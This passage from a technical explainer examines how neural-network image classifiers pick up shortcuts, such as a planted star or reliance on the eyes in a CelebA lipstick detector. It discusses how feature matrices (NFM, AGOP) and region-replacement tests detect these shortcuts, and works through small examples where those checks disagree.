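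With the star, the delay ends when the network starts using the shortcut. Test accuracy rises because the test images contain the star too. A developer who chose the version with the highest test accuracy would therefore choose one that depends on the star. On ordinary photographs, that version might be no better than the earlier one. If someone swapped the star's colours, a network that used only the star would get nearly every image wrong. The experiment is a good demonstration that a feature matrix can reveal reliance on a shortcut that is not visible in the accuracy curve, or that even looks like progress there.

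The network's matrix and accuracy changed together, which doesn't prove that one change caused the other. The same experiment with an RFM gives more direct evidence. The RFM's training accuracy was 100% throughout, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over three rounds. Only the matrix differed between refits, so the improvement must have come from the change in the matrix, where the star pixels had gained weight.

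The class imbalance probably contributed to the delay. With 53 trucks and 500 planes, the star pixel's sum in the earlier calculation falls to 53, and the ordinary pixel's becomes 26.5 − 300 = −273.5. After one step from zero, the ordinary pixel would be about 27 times as bright as the star. This calculation is only suggestive, because the network started from larger random weights and Adam evens out differences in step size. But Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, also produced delayed generalisation by sampling some sub-categories more than others, so that the training and test data differed. The two sets also differ in the star experiment, where planes make up 90% of the training images and 50% of the test images.

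The researchers added a penalty on large coefficients to slow the RFM down and make the change visible. Without the penalty, the RFM reached 100% test accuracy in a single round.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a simple model in which a delay can arise without any imbalance. One input always gives the label but is weak, with strength ε, and d further inputs are pure noise. The model first fits the training labels through chance patterns in the noise, and learns the useful input over a time of order 1/ε. Its test accuracy is

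Φ(θ / |w|)

where θ is the contribution of the useful input, |w| is the length of the list of noise weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reaching 95% requires θ to be about 1.64 times |w|. Accuracy can therefore rise because the useful input gains weight or because the memorised noise fades, and the curve alone does not distinguish the two.

The model is only an analogy for the star experiment, because Gning and Dohmatob derive their delays for data with fewer noise inputs than training images. Each star picture has 27,648 input values, and there are about 442 training images. With so many noise inputs and a weak signal, their model never learns the useful input and stays at chance.

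### Why training favours simple cues

Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that their ansatz accounts for shortcuts because changing the star affects the prediction more than changing anything else, so training gives the star more weight. This explains how the network's dependence on the star grows once it exists, but not why the network became sensitive to the star rather than to wings or wheels.

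The usual answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complex ones are available. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If one class has low values and the other has high values, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, the boundary needs four.

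They then built data with one single-cut feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Networks used only the single-cut feature, even with 249 banded features present. When the researchers removed the single-cut feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another data set, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the seven-band features could give 100%. Fully connected networks reached about 94% to 95% on test data, and randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. They had relied on the less predictive feature, so a shortcut can displace a better cue even when it is imperfect.

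Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, using data with one single-cut input, one three-band input and many noise inputs. After a short period of training, the weights on the single-cut input are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band input, where d is the number of inputs. The sum from the star calculation gives some intuition for why. When one class occupies the middle band and the other is split evenly between the outer two, both classes have the same average, so the positive and negative terms cancel. They don't cancel for the single-cut input, so only its weights grow from the first step.

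The strength of the bias depends on the training method and the cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) planted a single pixel in MNIST digits and varied its intensity. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, so SGD did better than Muon, a newer training method that learns features more evenly. When the pixel was bright, SGD's bias favoured the shortcut and Muon did better. The stars in STL-10 are at the bright end of this range.

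More training doesn't necessarily help. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) trained for longer on joined digits and photographs and found no late improvement on test pictures that broke the link between them. More data can help, but only under certain conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a complex rule is favored only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the length it adds. As the data grow, the exceptions to a shortcut take more length to describe, and networks move on to more complex features. A star that always matches the label has no exceptions, so on this account no amount of such data would make the network use the planes.

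However, not all networks show this bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit task and reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs.

### A shortcut learned before an XOR rule

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how features compete during training. They built both the shortcut and the core feature from inputs of +1 or −1. In one version, each feature was the product of several inputs, and a product of more inputs is harder to learn. Networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, but they still learned it eventually when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. They also retained the shortcut in a largely separate group of units.

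Qiu and colleagues derived a rate for the slowdown. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction q of examples and the network has already learned it, the gradient for the core feature is multiplied by 4q(1 − q). That factor is 0.36 at 90% agreement, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. However, they assumed that the network had already split into two parts, and their argument for why the shortcut is learned first relied on training the layers one at a time.

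LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, removed these assumptions for one task. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

which is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule. The third input x₃ is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The other inputs are noise.

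Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label on its own, since each averages zero in both classes. The average of x₃ is 1 − 2λ in one class and −(1 − 2λ) in the other, so a network can start using x₃ immediately, but it has to combine x₁ and x₂ before either is useful.

LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together by SGD with step size η, using fresh examples at every step. They prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, then with high probability, after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. Without the shortcut, the network learns the XOR rule with a comparable amount of training.

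The proof follows the weights through two phases. Early on, the weights for the shortcut and the XOR rule grow by a similar percentage at each step. The shortcut also gets a fixed push that is larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. With d = 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 100, so the shortcut soon dominates.

Later in training, the shortcut hinders learning of the XOR rule. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is its margin, a measure of how confidently the network classifies it correctly. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once the shortcut gives the majority examples large margins, they contribute little to learning anything else. Each minority example still has a large effect, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

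If λ stays fixed as d grows, the theorem no longer applies. In simulations with a large enough λ, the XOR rule did overtake the shortcut, and as in the work of Qiu and colleagues, separate units carried the two. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit, for which the weight on the XOR rule grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do. With a step size of 0.05 and a starting XOR weight of 0.01, the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps at 10% and 1,200 at 1%. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which the examples that contradict a shortcut drive further learning once the network has mastered it.

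The planted-star training set has no such examples, so λ is zero, which makes R zero, and nothing in the set penalises the network for ignoring the planes and trucks. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover those experiments. It concerns two-layer networks trained on each example only once, with inputs of +1 or −1, one shortcut and one core feature. The star networks had more layers and were trained on the same photographs repeatedly. Real photographs also contain many cues of varying difficulty, so the theory can't predict which ones a classifier will use.

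## The lipstick classifier that relied on the eyes

CelebA's lipstick labels have no deliberately planted shortcut, so there is no known answer to compare a map against. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 40,000 of the portraits, each 96 by 96 pixels, to detect whether the person is wearing lipstick. The network classified 90.79% of the test portraits correctly, but the eyes were the bright region in the diagonal maps of both its NFM and its AGOP.

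In a follow-up replacement test, the researchers gave every test face one person's lips, and accuracy fell by only 3.66 points, to 87.13%. When they gave every face one person's eyes instead, accuracy fell by 27.22 points, to 63.57%.

In this case, the map showed which region to replace, so nobody had to suspect the eyes beforehand. A person still had to notice that it was odd for a lipstick classifier to rely on them.

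### The procedure

The same steps work for any classifier whose gradients are available, as long as the images are aligned.

1. Train the classifier on a balanced set of images and keep a balanced test set. The researchers capped their data at 50,000 portraits, 25,000 from each class, and held back a fifth for validation, which leaves the 40,000.
2. Compute the diagonal of the AGOP by averaging the squared gradients over the images. There is no need to build the full matrix.
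3. Draw the diagonal as an image and look for bright regions that don't belong to the task.
4. Turn the suspicious region into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold. In a related CelebA experiment, the researchers rescaled the diagonal to run from 0 to 1 and kept the values above 0.05. Because the diagonal contains squares, this keeps pixels whose typical effect is at least about 22% of the strongest pixel's (0.22 is the square root of 0.05).
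5. Choose a donor image.
6. Copy the donor's pixels into every test image wherever the mask applies.
7. Run the same classifier on the altered images, without retraining it, and compare the accuracy with the original. Then repeat the last three steps with a mask over the core feature.

If x is a test image, d is the donor image, and m is a list with a 1 for every input value inside the mask and a 0 for every other, the altered image is

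x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Alignment matters for step 6 as well as for the map, since the same mask has to land on the eyes of every face, including the donor's.

None of these steps requires the NFM, so the lipstick test would still be valid even if the Neural Feature Ansatz failed for this network. The procedure isn't limited to fully connected networks either. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, the version of the work published in *Science*, reports that the AGOP also captures the features of convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer language models.

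### Why a small drop is informative

Suppose a classifier used only the lips. After the lip swap, every face has the same lips, so the classifier gives every face the same answer. On a balanced test set, that answer is right for one class and wrong for the other, so accuracy is exactly 50%, no matter whose lips they are. The same argument applies to a classifier that uses only the eyes.

| | Lips replaced | Eyes replaced |
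|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses only the lips | 50% | 90.79% |
| Classifier that uses only the eyes | 90.79% | 50% |
| The trained network | 87.13% | 63.57% |

The network's results are much closer to the second row. With the lips fixed, it could not use the person's own lips, yet it was still right 87.13% of the time. The eye swap is perhaps even stronger evidence, because the network got more than a third of the faces wrong even though each person's own lips remained in full view.

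A swap can change more answers than the drop in accuracy shows, because it may also turn some wrong answers into right ones. Even so, the lip swap changed fewer answers than the eye swap. The network began with 9.21% of its answers wrong. If the lip swap had corrected all of these, it would have had to turn another 12.87% from right to wrong to produce a net loss of 3.66 points, so it changed at most 22.08% of the answers. The eye swap changed at least 27.22%.

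Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe 63.57% as slightly above chance, which understates the result. The network's accuracy was originally 40.79 points above chance and was still 13.57 points above it after the eye swap, about a third of the original margin. Random variation would not explain a margin that large on a test set of even 1,000 portraits. The network is better described as relying mainly on the eyes, since it was also using something outside the eye mask, possibly the lips, eyebrows, skin or hair.

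### The same test on other models

The result does not rest on a single network. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers ran the test on a different lipstick network, with an accuracy of 90.53%, and on a network that detects earrings, with an accuracy of 76.11%. They also ran it on an RFM, the kernel machine that reuses its own AGOP, trained to detect lipstick. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

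| Model | Core region replaced | Eyes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick network, later version | 3.66 (lips) | 27.22 |
| Lipstick network, earlier version | 4.87 (lips) | 35.21 |
| Lipstick RFM | 6.02 (lips) | 39.06 |
| Earring network, earlier version | 4.53 (ears) | 22.86 |

In the earlier version, the lipstick network scored 55.32% after the eye swap and the earring network scored 53.25%. "Slightly above chance" would be a fair description of those results.

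The earlier version also gives the size of each mask, which answers an obvious objection. If the eye mask had been larger than the lip mask, it would have destroyed more of the picture, and a larger drop would mean little. In fact it was smaller. The researchers list 477 "pixels" for the eyes and 1,260 for the lips. For the ears they list 17,280, which is more than the 9,216 pixels in the whole picture, so they must be counting the three colour values separately. Divided by three, the masks are:

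| Mask | Pixels | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes (lipstick task) | 159 | 1.7% |
| Lips | 420 | 4.6% |
| Eyes (earring task) | 142 | 1.5% |
| Ears | 5,760 | 62.5% |

In the earring test, the researchers replaced nearly two thirds of every picture with parts of one man's portrait, and the network lost 4.53 points. They then replaced 142 pixels around the eyes, and it lost 22.86 points. If the network failed whenever part of a picture was replaced, the larger replacement would have caused the larger drop.

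The later version doesn't give the mask sizes, and it describes the lipstick network inconsistently. According to the caption, the network has five hidden layers, but according to the methods appendix, it has two hidden layers with 5 units each. This discrepancy would make it hard to reproduce 63.57% exactly. Even if the network was that narrow, narrowness can't be the main reason it relied on the eyes, because the network in the earlier version had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and lost even more accuracy when the eyes changed. Narrowness might still contribute, since a first layer with 5 units reduces the whole picture to five weighted sums, which could leave little room for other regions.

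The caption also refers to "masking" the eyes and lips, while the text refers to replacing them. By "masking", the caption probably means marking out the region to be replaced, since the earlier version says that the eyes and lips came from a specific man. If the eyes had been blacked out instead, this would be an ablation test, and the network might have failed simply because its training data contained hardly any faces without eyes.

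### Missing controls

The researchers chose the eye pixels because the model was sensitive to them, but they chose the lip pixels simply because they show the lips. This difference in selection favors the eye region when the two are compared.

This is less circular than it sounds, because in the earlier version the researchers took the eye mask from the RFM and applied it to a neural network that had played no part in choosing it. A mask covering the lips also includes whichever lip pixels the network is most sensitive to, so selecting pixels within the lips more carefully could hardly have produced a much larger drop.

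The unequal selection leaves open how unusual the eyes are. The network might lose 20 points when a patch of forehead is replaced, in which case the eyes would not be unusual. The ear result makes this unlikely for the earring network, but there is no such result for the lipstick network. The control is to move the eye mask to, say, 200 random positions on the face and run the swap at each. The mask should keep its shape, because scattered pixels may affect a network differently from a compact patch. If none of the 200 swaps caused as large a drop as the eye swap, the eyes would rank in the top 0.5% of positions tested.

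A bigger weakness is that the test uses a single donor. Suppose a network adds a score for the eyes to a score for the rest of the face and answers "lipstick" if the total is positive. The score for the rest of the face is +1 or −1, with the right sign in 80% of portraits. If the donor's eyes score −3, every total is negative and accuracy is 50%. If they score −0.5, the rest of the face decides the sign and accuracy is 80%. The network is the same in both cases, but it looks wholly dependent on the eyes only with the first donor. The choice of donor could explain some of the gap between 55.32% in the earlier version and 63.57% in the later one.

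The donor's label also matters, because a man's eyes presumably count as evidence against lipstick. If the network uses the eyes, it should start to miss lipstick wearers but still be right about everyone else. In the extreme case, it would be right on all of the bare-lipped faces and only 27.14% of the lipstick wearers, which averages to 63.57%. If the pasted eyes merely disrupted its classifications, it might instead be right on 63.57% of each class. Counting the errors by class would help to distinguish these explanations, and a tester can do that with the results of the same run.

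A fuller version of the test would use a different donor for each face and choose the donors by label. The second column below gives the accuracy of a network that uses only the eyes, and the third gives the accuracy of one that doesn't use the eyes but makes more errors when any patch is pasted in.

| Donor for each face | Uses only the eyes | Confused by pasting |
|---|---|---|
| Random person with the same label | About 91% | Lower than before |
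| Random person | About 50% | Equally low |
| Random person with the opposite label | About 9% | Equally low |

The bottom row is the most useful. Confusion or guessing would not push accuracy far below 50% on a balanced test set, so a score of 20% would mean that the network was classifying faces by the donors' eyes. The top row shows whether the pasting itself lowers accuracy, since each face still has eyes that match its label.

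Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't report replacing the eyes and lips together. If the two effects added up, replacing both would lower accuracy by 30.88 points, to 59.91%. A much larger drop would suggest that the lips matter little while the eyes are intact but more once the eyes are replaced. A network that used only these two regions would fall to 50%, so any accuracy above that would have to come from the rest of the face.

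The seam around a pasted patch is a smaller worry, because a fully connected network, unlike a convolutional one, has no filters that detect edges everywhere in the picture. Brightness may matter more. In the earlier version, the researchers scaled each image so that the squares of its values add up to 1, so eyes from a dark photograph can come out lighter or darker against the new face depending on whether the tester pastes them before or after the scaling. Matching the patch's average brightness to that of the eyes it replaces would remove most of this difference.

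### Are the eyes spurious?

Eyes might predict lipstick because people who wear it may also wear eye make-up. *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2019) had already found a CelebA lipstick classifier that used the wrong regions of the image, and linked the problem to make-up on several parts of the face, including the eyes and eyebrows. It used Grad-CAM, a method for drawing heatmaps of the image regions that contribute to a convolutional network's prediction. On the example portraits, the heatmaps covered the mouth but also the eyes, eyebrows and other regions. This is independent support from a different kind of network and a different test, though a heatmap does not show how much accuracy depends on each region.

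The eyes are irrelevant to lipstick in the sense that they are not part of what "wearing lipstick" means. But they still carry information about it if people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up as well, since both often come from the same decision to put on make-up. The eyes are therefore a less clear-cut case of a spurious feature than a star in the corner of a photograph.

A made-up example shows when a classifier can reasonably use the eyes to detect lipstick. Half the people in a set of portraits wear lipstick, and 80% of the lipstick wearers have eye make-up, compared with 20% of the others. If the lips are too blurred to judge, seeing eye make-up raises the probability of lipstick from 50% to 80%, so a good classifier should use it. Now suppose the lips are clear, and their colour is 99 times as likely with lipstick as without. If the two cues are independent within each class,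 the odds of lipstick are 99 × 4 = 396 to 1 with eye make-up and 99 × 0.25, or about 25 to 1, without it. The eyes then hardly matter, because the probability of lipstick is 99.7% with eye make-up and 96% without it.

On this view, the network should use the eyes only to decide doubtful portraits. Instead, the trained network relied mainly on them. It kept nearly all of its accuracy when the lips carried no information, but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the eyes carried none, even though the real lips were still visible. This is a fault whether or not one calls the eyes spurious. The network would probably have difficulty classifying a woman with bright red lipstick and no eye make-up, which a person could do easily.

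The lipstick network may have used the eyes to identify women rather than to detect eye make-up. The earring network also relied on the eyes, and eyeliner has less to do with earrings than with lipstick. Most of the people with lipstick or earrings in these portraits are presumably women, so identifying women would help with both tasks. A diagonal map can't distinguish the two explanations, but a test set of women only, half of them with lipstick, could. On this set, a network that depended on the eyes only to identify women would score little better than 50%, while one that used them to detect make-up would keep much of its accuracy.

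This would also affect how serious the problem is. A shop that wants to find customers who like make-up might be content with a classifier that detects eyeliner. It would have less reason to accept one that labels almost every woman as wearing lipstick, and it could find out more cheaply which customers are women.

Errors in the labels may be part of the cause. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that decides whether a person's mouth is slightly open. When the network answered yes, heatmaps highlighted the mouth, but when it answered no, they highlighted the area around the eyes. Eye make-up can't explain this, because the network was judging the mouth. The researchers then trained a network on cleaned labels, and its heatmaps highlighted the mouth for both answers.

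CelebA has many such errors. Wu and colleagues had two people label the 40 attributes independently, and the two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12. For high cheekbones, pointed noses and oval faces, their agreement was essentially random. CelebA also contains 5,068 duplicate appearances of faces, and between 10 (0.2%) and 860 (17%) of these had contradictory labels, depending on the attribute.

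Someone labelling a small photograph for lipstick may well judge by the whole face when the lips are unclear, and mark "lipstick" for anyone who looks made up. The label would then partly describe make-up in general, and the eyes would be closer to a core feature of the label as people applied it. Some of the network's 90.79% would come from reproducing the labellers' habits. To find out how much, one could relabel a few hundred test portraits from close-up crops of the mouth, which hide the eyes, and score the network against the new labels.

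*Examining CNN Representations with respect to Dataset Bias* (2017) had warned even earlier that a low error rate on attributes like these doesn't guarantee a good representation of them. The study trained convolutional networks on cropped CelebA faces and on scene photographs, then looked for attributes that the networks represent with patterns in the wrong position. It used the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and tends to be large when the patterns are misplaced. Like the AGOP map, this method points to suspicious attributes without anyone naming a shortcut first.

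*Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2019) also describes an attempt to repair the lipstick classifier. A user marks the region that matters, and further training directs the network towards it. Afterwards the heatmaps covered only the mouth and accuracy improved greatly, which suggests that the lips contained enough information to detect lipstick. The method depends on software that locates the parts of the face, and that software's mistakes affected the results. A lip swap would be a good test of the repair. If the retrained network uses only the mouth, giving every face the same lips should reduce its accuracy to 50%.

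## Small models in which the checks disagree

On the lipstick classifier, the diagonal map and the eye swap identified the same region, but such agreement isn't guaranteed. The four classifiers below are small enough to solve by hand, and in each one the first-layer weights (NFM), the gradients (AGOP) and a replacement test don't all agree about one input. Each classifier outputs "yes" when its score f is positive.

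| Classifier | Input | NFM diagonal | AGOP diagonal | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10b + v, with b = 0 in every image | b | 100 | 100 | Swapping b between images changes nothing |
| f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with x = 2 in every image | x | 1 | 0 | Setting x to 0 moves f from 1 to 0 |
| f = c₁ + c₂ + c₃, with every cue equal to the label | c₁ | 1 | 1 | Fixing c₁ costs nothing, but fixing c₁ and c₂ costs 50 points |
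| f = v + max(0, 3r − 1), with r = 1 in 1% of images and 0 in the rest | r | 9 | 0.09 | Removing r costs 0.1 points, but adding it everywhere costs 40.1 |

### A pixel that never varies

In the first classifier, v is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, while b is a pixel in the black border of a scan and is 0 in every image. The gradient is 10 for b and 1 for v in every image, so the feature matrix has diagonal entries of 100 for b and 1 for v. But because b is always 0, it never affects the classifier's answer, and replacing it with the b of a random donor image leaves accuracy at 100%. Replacing v in the same way reduces accuracy to 50%.

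A real network could end up like this because plain gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights of a pixel that is always 0, such as one in the black margins around the planted digits. Subtracting the starting weights, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, would remove b from the NFM but not from the AGOP, which is computed from the finished classifier. Starting with tiny weights largely avoids the problem in both matrices.

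Because b is constant, it can't predict anything and so by definition isn't a shortcut, but it is still a weakness. If a new scanner prints a white mark in the border, so that b = 1, the score becomes 11 or 9 and the classifier outputs "yes" for everyone. The map reveals this weakness, but a swap between images from the old scanner can't.

An auditor who only wants to know about the present data can multiply each diagonal value by the variance of its pixel. Suppose a linear classifier gives a pixel the weight w. Replacing the pixel's value x with the value x′ from an independent random donor changes the score by w(x′ − x), and the average square of this change is

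2w² Var(x)

This is 0 for b and 2 for v. For a nonlinear network, the correction is only approximate because the gradient may change between x and x′.

### A response that has levelled off

Suppose x is the darkness of a hospital tag. The second classifier's score equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If every X-ray the auditor has shows a dark tag, with x = 2, the gradient is 0 on all of them, so the AGOP is also 0. Yet erasing the tag lowers the score from 1 to 0. The single hidden unit has a weight of −1, so the NFM entry is 1, which does show the dependence.

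Adding some X-rays without tags would fix this particular case. At x = 0 the slope is 1, so an equal mix of tagged and untagged images gives an AGOP entry of 0.5. But a network can also be flat at both ends. The score

f = max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 1.5)

is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, with a slope of 0 in both places. No mix of tagged and untagged images would make the tag visible in the AGOP, although swapping tags between the two groups would reverse every answer.

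Probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. Many classifiers convert a score into a probability p with an S-shaped function whose slope is p(1 − p). That slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Squaring these slopes gives an image the classifier is sure about only about 1/640 the weight of a doubtful one. Taking the gradient of the score instead of the probability avoids this.

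Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method, accounts for the score levelling off by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplying that average by the distance between them. In the tag example, the score's slope is 1 over the first half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the change in the score.

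It doesn't solve the problem in every case, though. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) compares it with the AGOP's diagonal on 8-by-8-pixel images in which a known four-pixel shape determines the class. The paper scores each method by dividing the number of pixels shared by the highlighted area and the true shape by the number of pixels in either.

| Task | AGOP diagonal | Integrated Gradients | Random map |
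|---|---|---|---|
| Shape multiplies a random background | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

When the shape multiplied the background, the gradient at the shape's pixels depended on the noise there, so averaging the gradient over many images helped. But the averaged gradient spread over the whole frame if the shape moved.

The gradient can also err in the opposite direction. Tansley and colleagues use the function

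f = (1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂

to show that two functions can be nearly equal and have very different AGOPs. It is just as useful as a warning about maps. With n = 10, the first term is a ripple that never exceeds 0.1 in size, but its slope reaches 10. If x₁ is spread evenly between −π and π, the AGOP entries are 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Swapping x₁ between images changes the score by at most 0.2. If x₂ is +1 or −1, no such swap changes an answer. A bright patch may therefore mean that the network's output is jagged there and not that it depends much on the content.

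### Cues that back each other up

The third classifier takes a majority vote of three cues. Each cue is +1 or −1 and always matches the label, so the score is 3 or −3 and accuracy is 100%. All three diagonal entries are 1.

If every image is given the first cue of a donor with c₁ = +1, the score becomes 3 for a true "yes" and −1 for a true "no", so every answer is still right. The same happens with either of the other cues. A tester who replaces one region at a time would therefore conclude that the classifier uses none of them. But if the tester fixes two cues at +1, the score is 3 or 1, so the classifier always answers "yes" and accuracy falls to 50%.

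Accuracy also depends on how the donors are chosen. If each image gets its first cue from one random donor and its second from another, accuracy is 75%, because the two replacements outvote the remaining cue only when both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. Accuracy is 50% when both cues come from the same random donor, since they are then always right or wrong together.

Recording the score as well as the accuracy would reveal the dependence with a single replacement, since fixing c₁ at +1 moves the score of every true "no" from −3 to −1. Regions can also be replaced together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a picture divided into 100 regions has 4,950 pairs. The map helps to choose which regions to combine, as it shows all three cues equally bright.

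Redundancy also means that the lipstick network may have learned something about lips, even though its loss after the lip swap was small.

### A cue in one image in a hundred

The fourth classifier is a numerical example of the rare logo that an averaged map nearly hides. Here r = 1 where the logo is present, and the slope of 3 in those images again averages to an entry of 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary cue v. In general, a cue with slope s in a fraction p of images has an entry of ps². A cue with slope 3 would have to appear in about 11% of images to look as bright as a cue with slope 1 in all of them.

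Suppose that v is +1 or −1 and is right in 90% of images, and that the logo appears only in images labelled "yes". The logo adds 2 to the score, so the score is positive whatever v is. The classifier is therefore right on every logo image and on 90% of the others, or 90.1% overall. A replacement test that blanks the logo's corner in every image lowers accuracy to 90%, a loss of 0.1 points that would be easy to miss.

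If the tester instead pastes the logo into every image, every score becomes positive and accuracy on a balanced test set falls to 50%. The direction of the replacement matters a great deal for a rare cue because removing the cue affects only the images that have it, while adding it affects all of them. To add the logo, the tester needs an image that contains it and has to choose that image as the donor.

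Taking the largest squared slope at each pixel instead of the average would also help, since it gives 9 for the logo and 1 for v. But a single odd image can then give any pixel a high score.

### Why the weights and the gradients part

The NFM and the AGOP differed in two of these examples, and a formula in Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, makes the reason clear. Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), where W holds the first-layer weights and g is everything after them. The chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, so

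NFM = WᵀW

AGOP = WᵀQW

where Q is the average of ∇g∇gᵀ over the images. Q describes how strongly the later layers respond to each of the first layer's sums. The NFM leaves it out, which amounts to assuming that the later layers respond to all the sums equally and separately.

For the logo, W is 3, and Q is 0.01 because the unit is active in 1% of images. So W² is 9 and W²Q is 0.09. For the dark tag, W is −1 and Q is 0.

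Later layers can also cancel what the first layer passes on. Suppose one unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the network adds them:

f = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

The NFM has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, so the two pixels look equally important. The AGOP has 4 and 0 on its diagonal, which is correct because x₂ has no effect on the model's output.

The reverse of this trick is to add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. If the unit puts a weight of 10 on some pixel, that pixel's NFM entry rises by 100 and the function doesn't change. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged, but makes the unit's contribution to the NFM four times as large. The AGOP depends only on the function and the images, so neither change affects it.

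### Linear networks of any depth

Training doesn't produce arbitrary weights, and in linear networks that is enough to tie the two matrices together. Tansley and colleagues rely on a condition called balance, which holds when each pair of neighbouring layers satisfies

W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂

and so on up the network. With two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and the AGOP is

W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

So the AGOP is the NFM squared. Each further layer adds one more factor of the NFM, so with L layers the NFM is the AGOP to the power 1/L. Gradient descent in infinitely small steps never changes the difference between the two sides of the balance condition, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced. The canceling network above isn't balanced, so this kind of training could not reach it from a balanced start.

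Real networks rarely start balanced, but weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks the imbalance. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) showed that with a decay rate of λ, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time. At λ = 0.01, it falls to about 37% of its previous value every 50 units of time. Tansley and colleagues use this result to prove that the gap between the AGOP and the NFM raised to the power L shrinks at least as fast.

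Their experiments fitted artificial functions of 20 inputs, using networks of linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer. With two linear layers, the cosine similarity between the NFM and the matching power of the AGOP was at least 0.98 in every setting they tabulate. With five linear layers, it was as low as 0.83 when the decay was weak, and at least 0.93 at λ = 0.01. A similarity of 0.83 is not impressive, since one of their five-layer networks had a similarity of 0.915 before any training.

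The exponent affects the contrast between pixels in a map. If the AGOP is diagonal and two pixels have entries of 100 and 1, their entries in the NFM are 10 and 1 for a balanced two-layer linear network, and about 2.5 and 1 for a five-layer one. Depth therefore makes a weak dependence easier to spot in the weights, but also makes a strong one easier to underestimate.

### A ReLU network for which no power works

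For nonlinear networks there is no such theorem, and Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂)

One hidden unit reads x₁ and the other reads x₂, each with a weight of 1, so the NFM is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of the data falls in each quadrant. The gradient is (1, 1) where both inputs are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) where only one is, and (0, 0) where neither is. Averaging the four outer products gives

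| AGOP | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **x₂** | 1/4 | 1/2 |

or one quarter of [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. Raising the matrix to a positive power α turns these into (3/4)^α and (1/4)^α, which are never equal, whereas the identity's eigenvalues are both 1. So no power of the AGOP is proportional to the NFM.

Even so, the diagonal maps look the same once their brightness is rescaled, because the diagonals are (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). The full matrices are also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Only the off-diagonal entries show that the output responds more when both inputs rise together.

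The diagonals agree here because each input is positive equally often. If x₁ were positive in 90% of images and x₂ in 10%, the AGOP's diagonal would be 0.9 and 0.1 while the NFM's stayed at 1 and 1, a milder version of the rare logo case.

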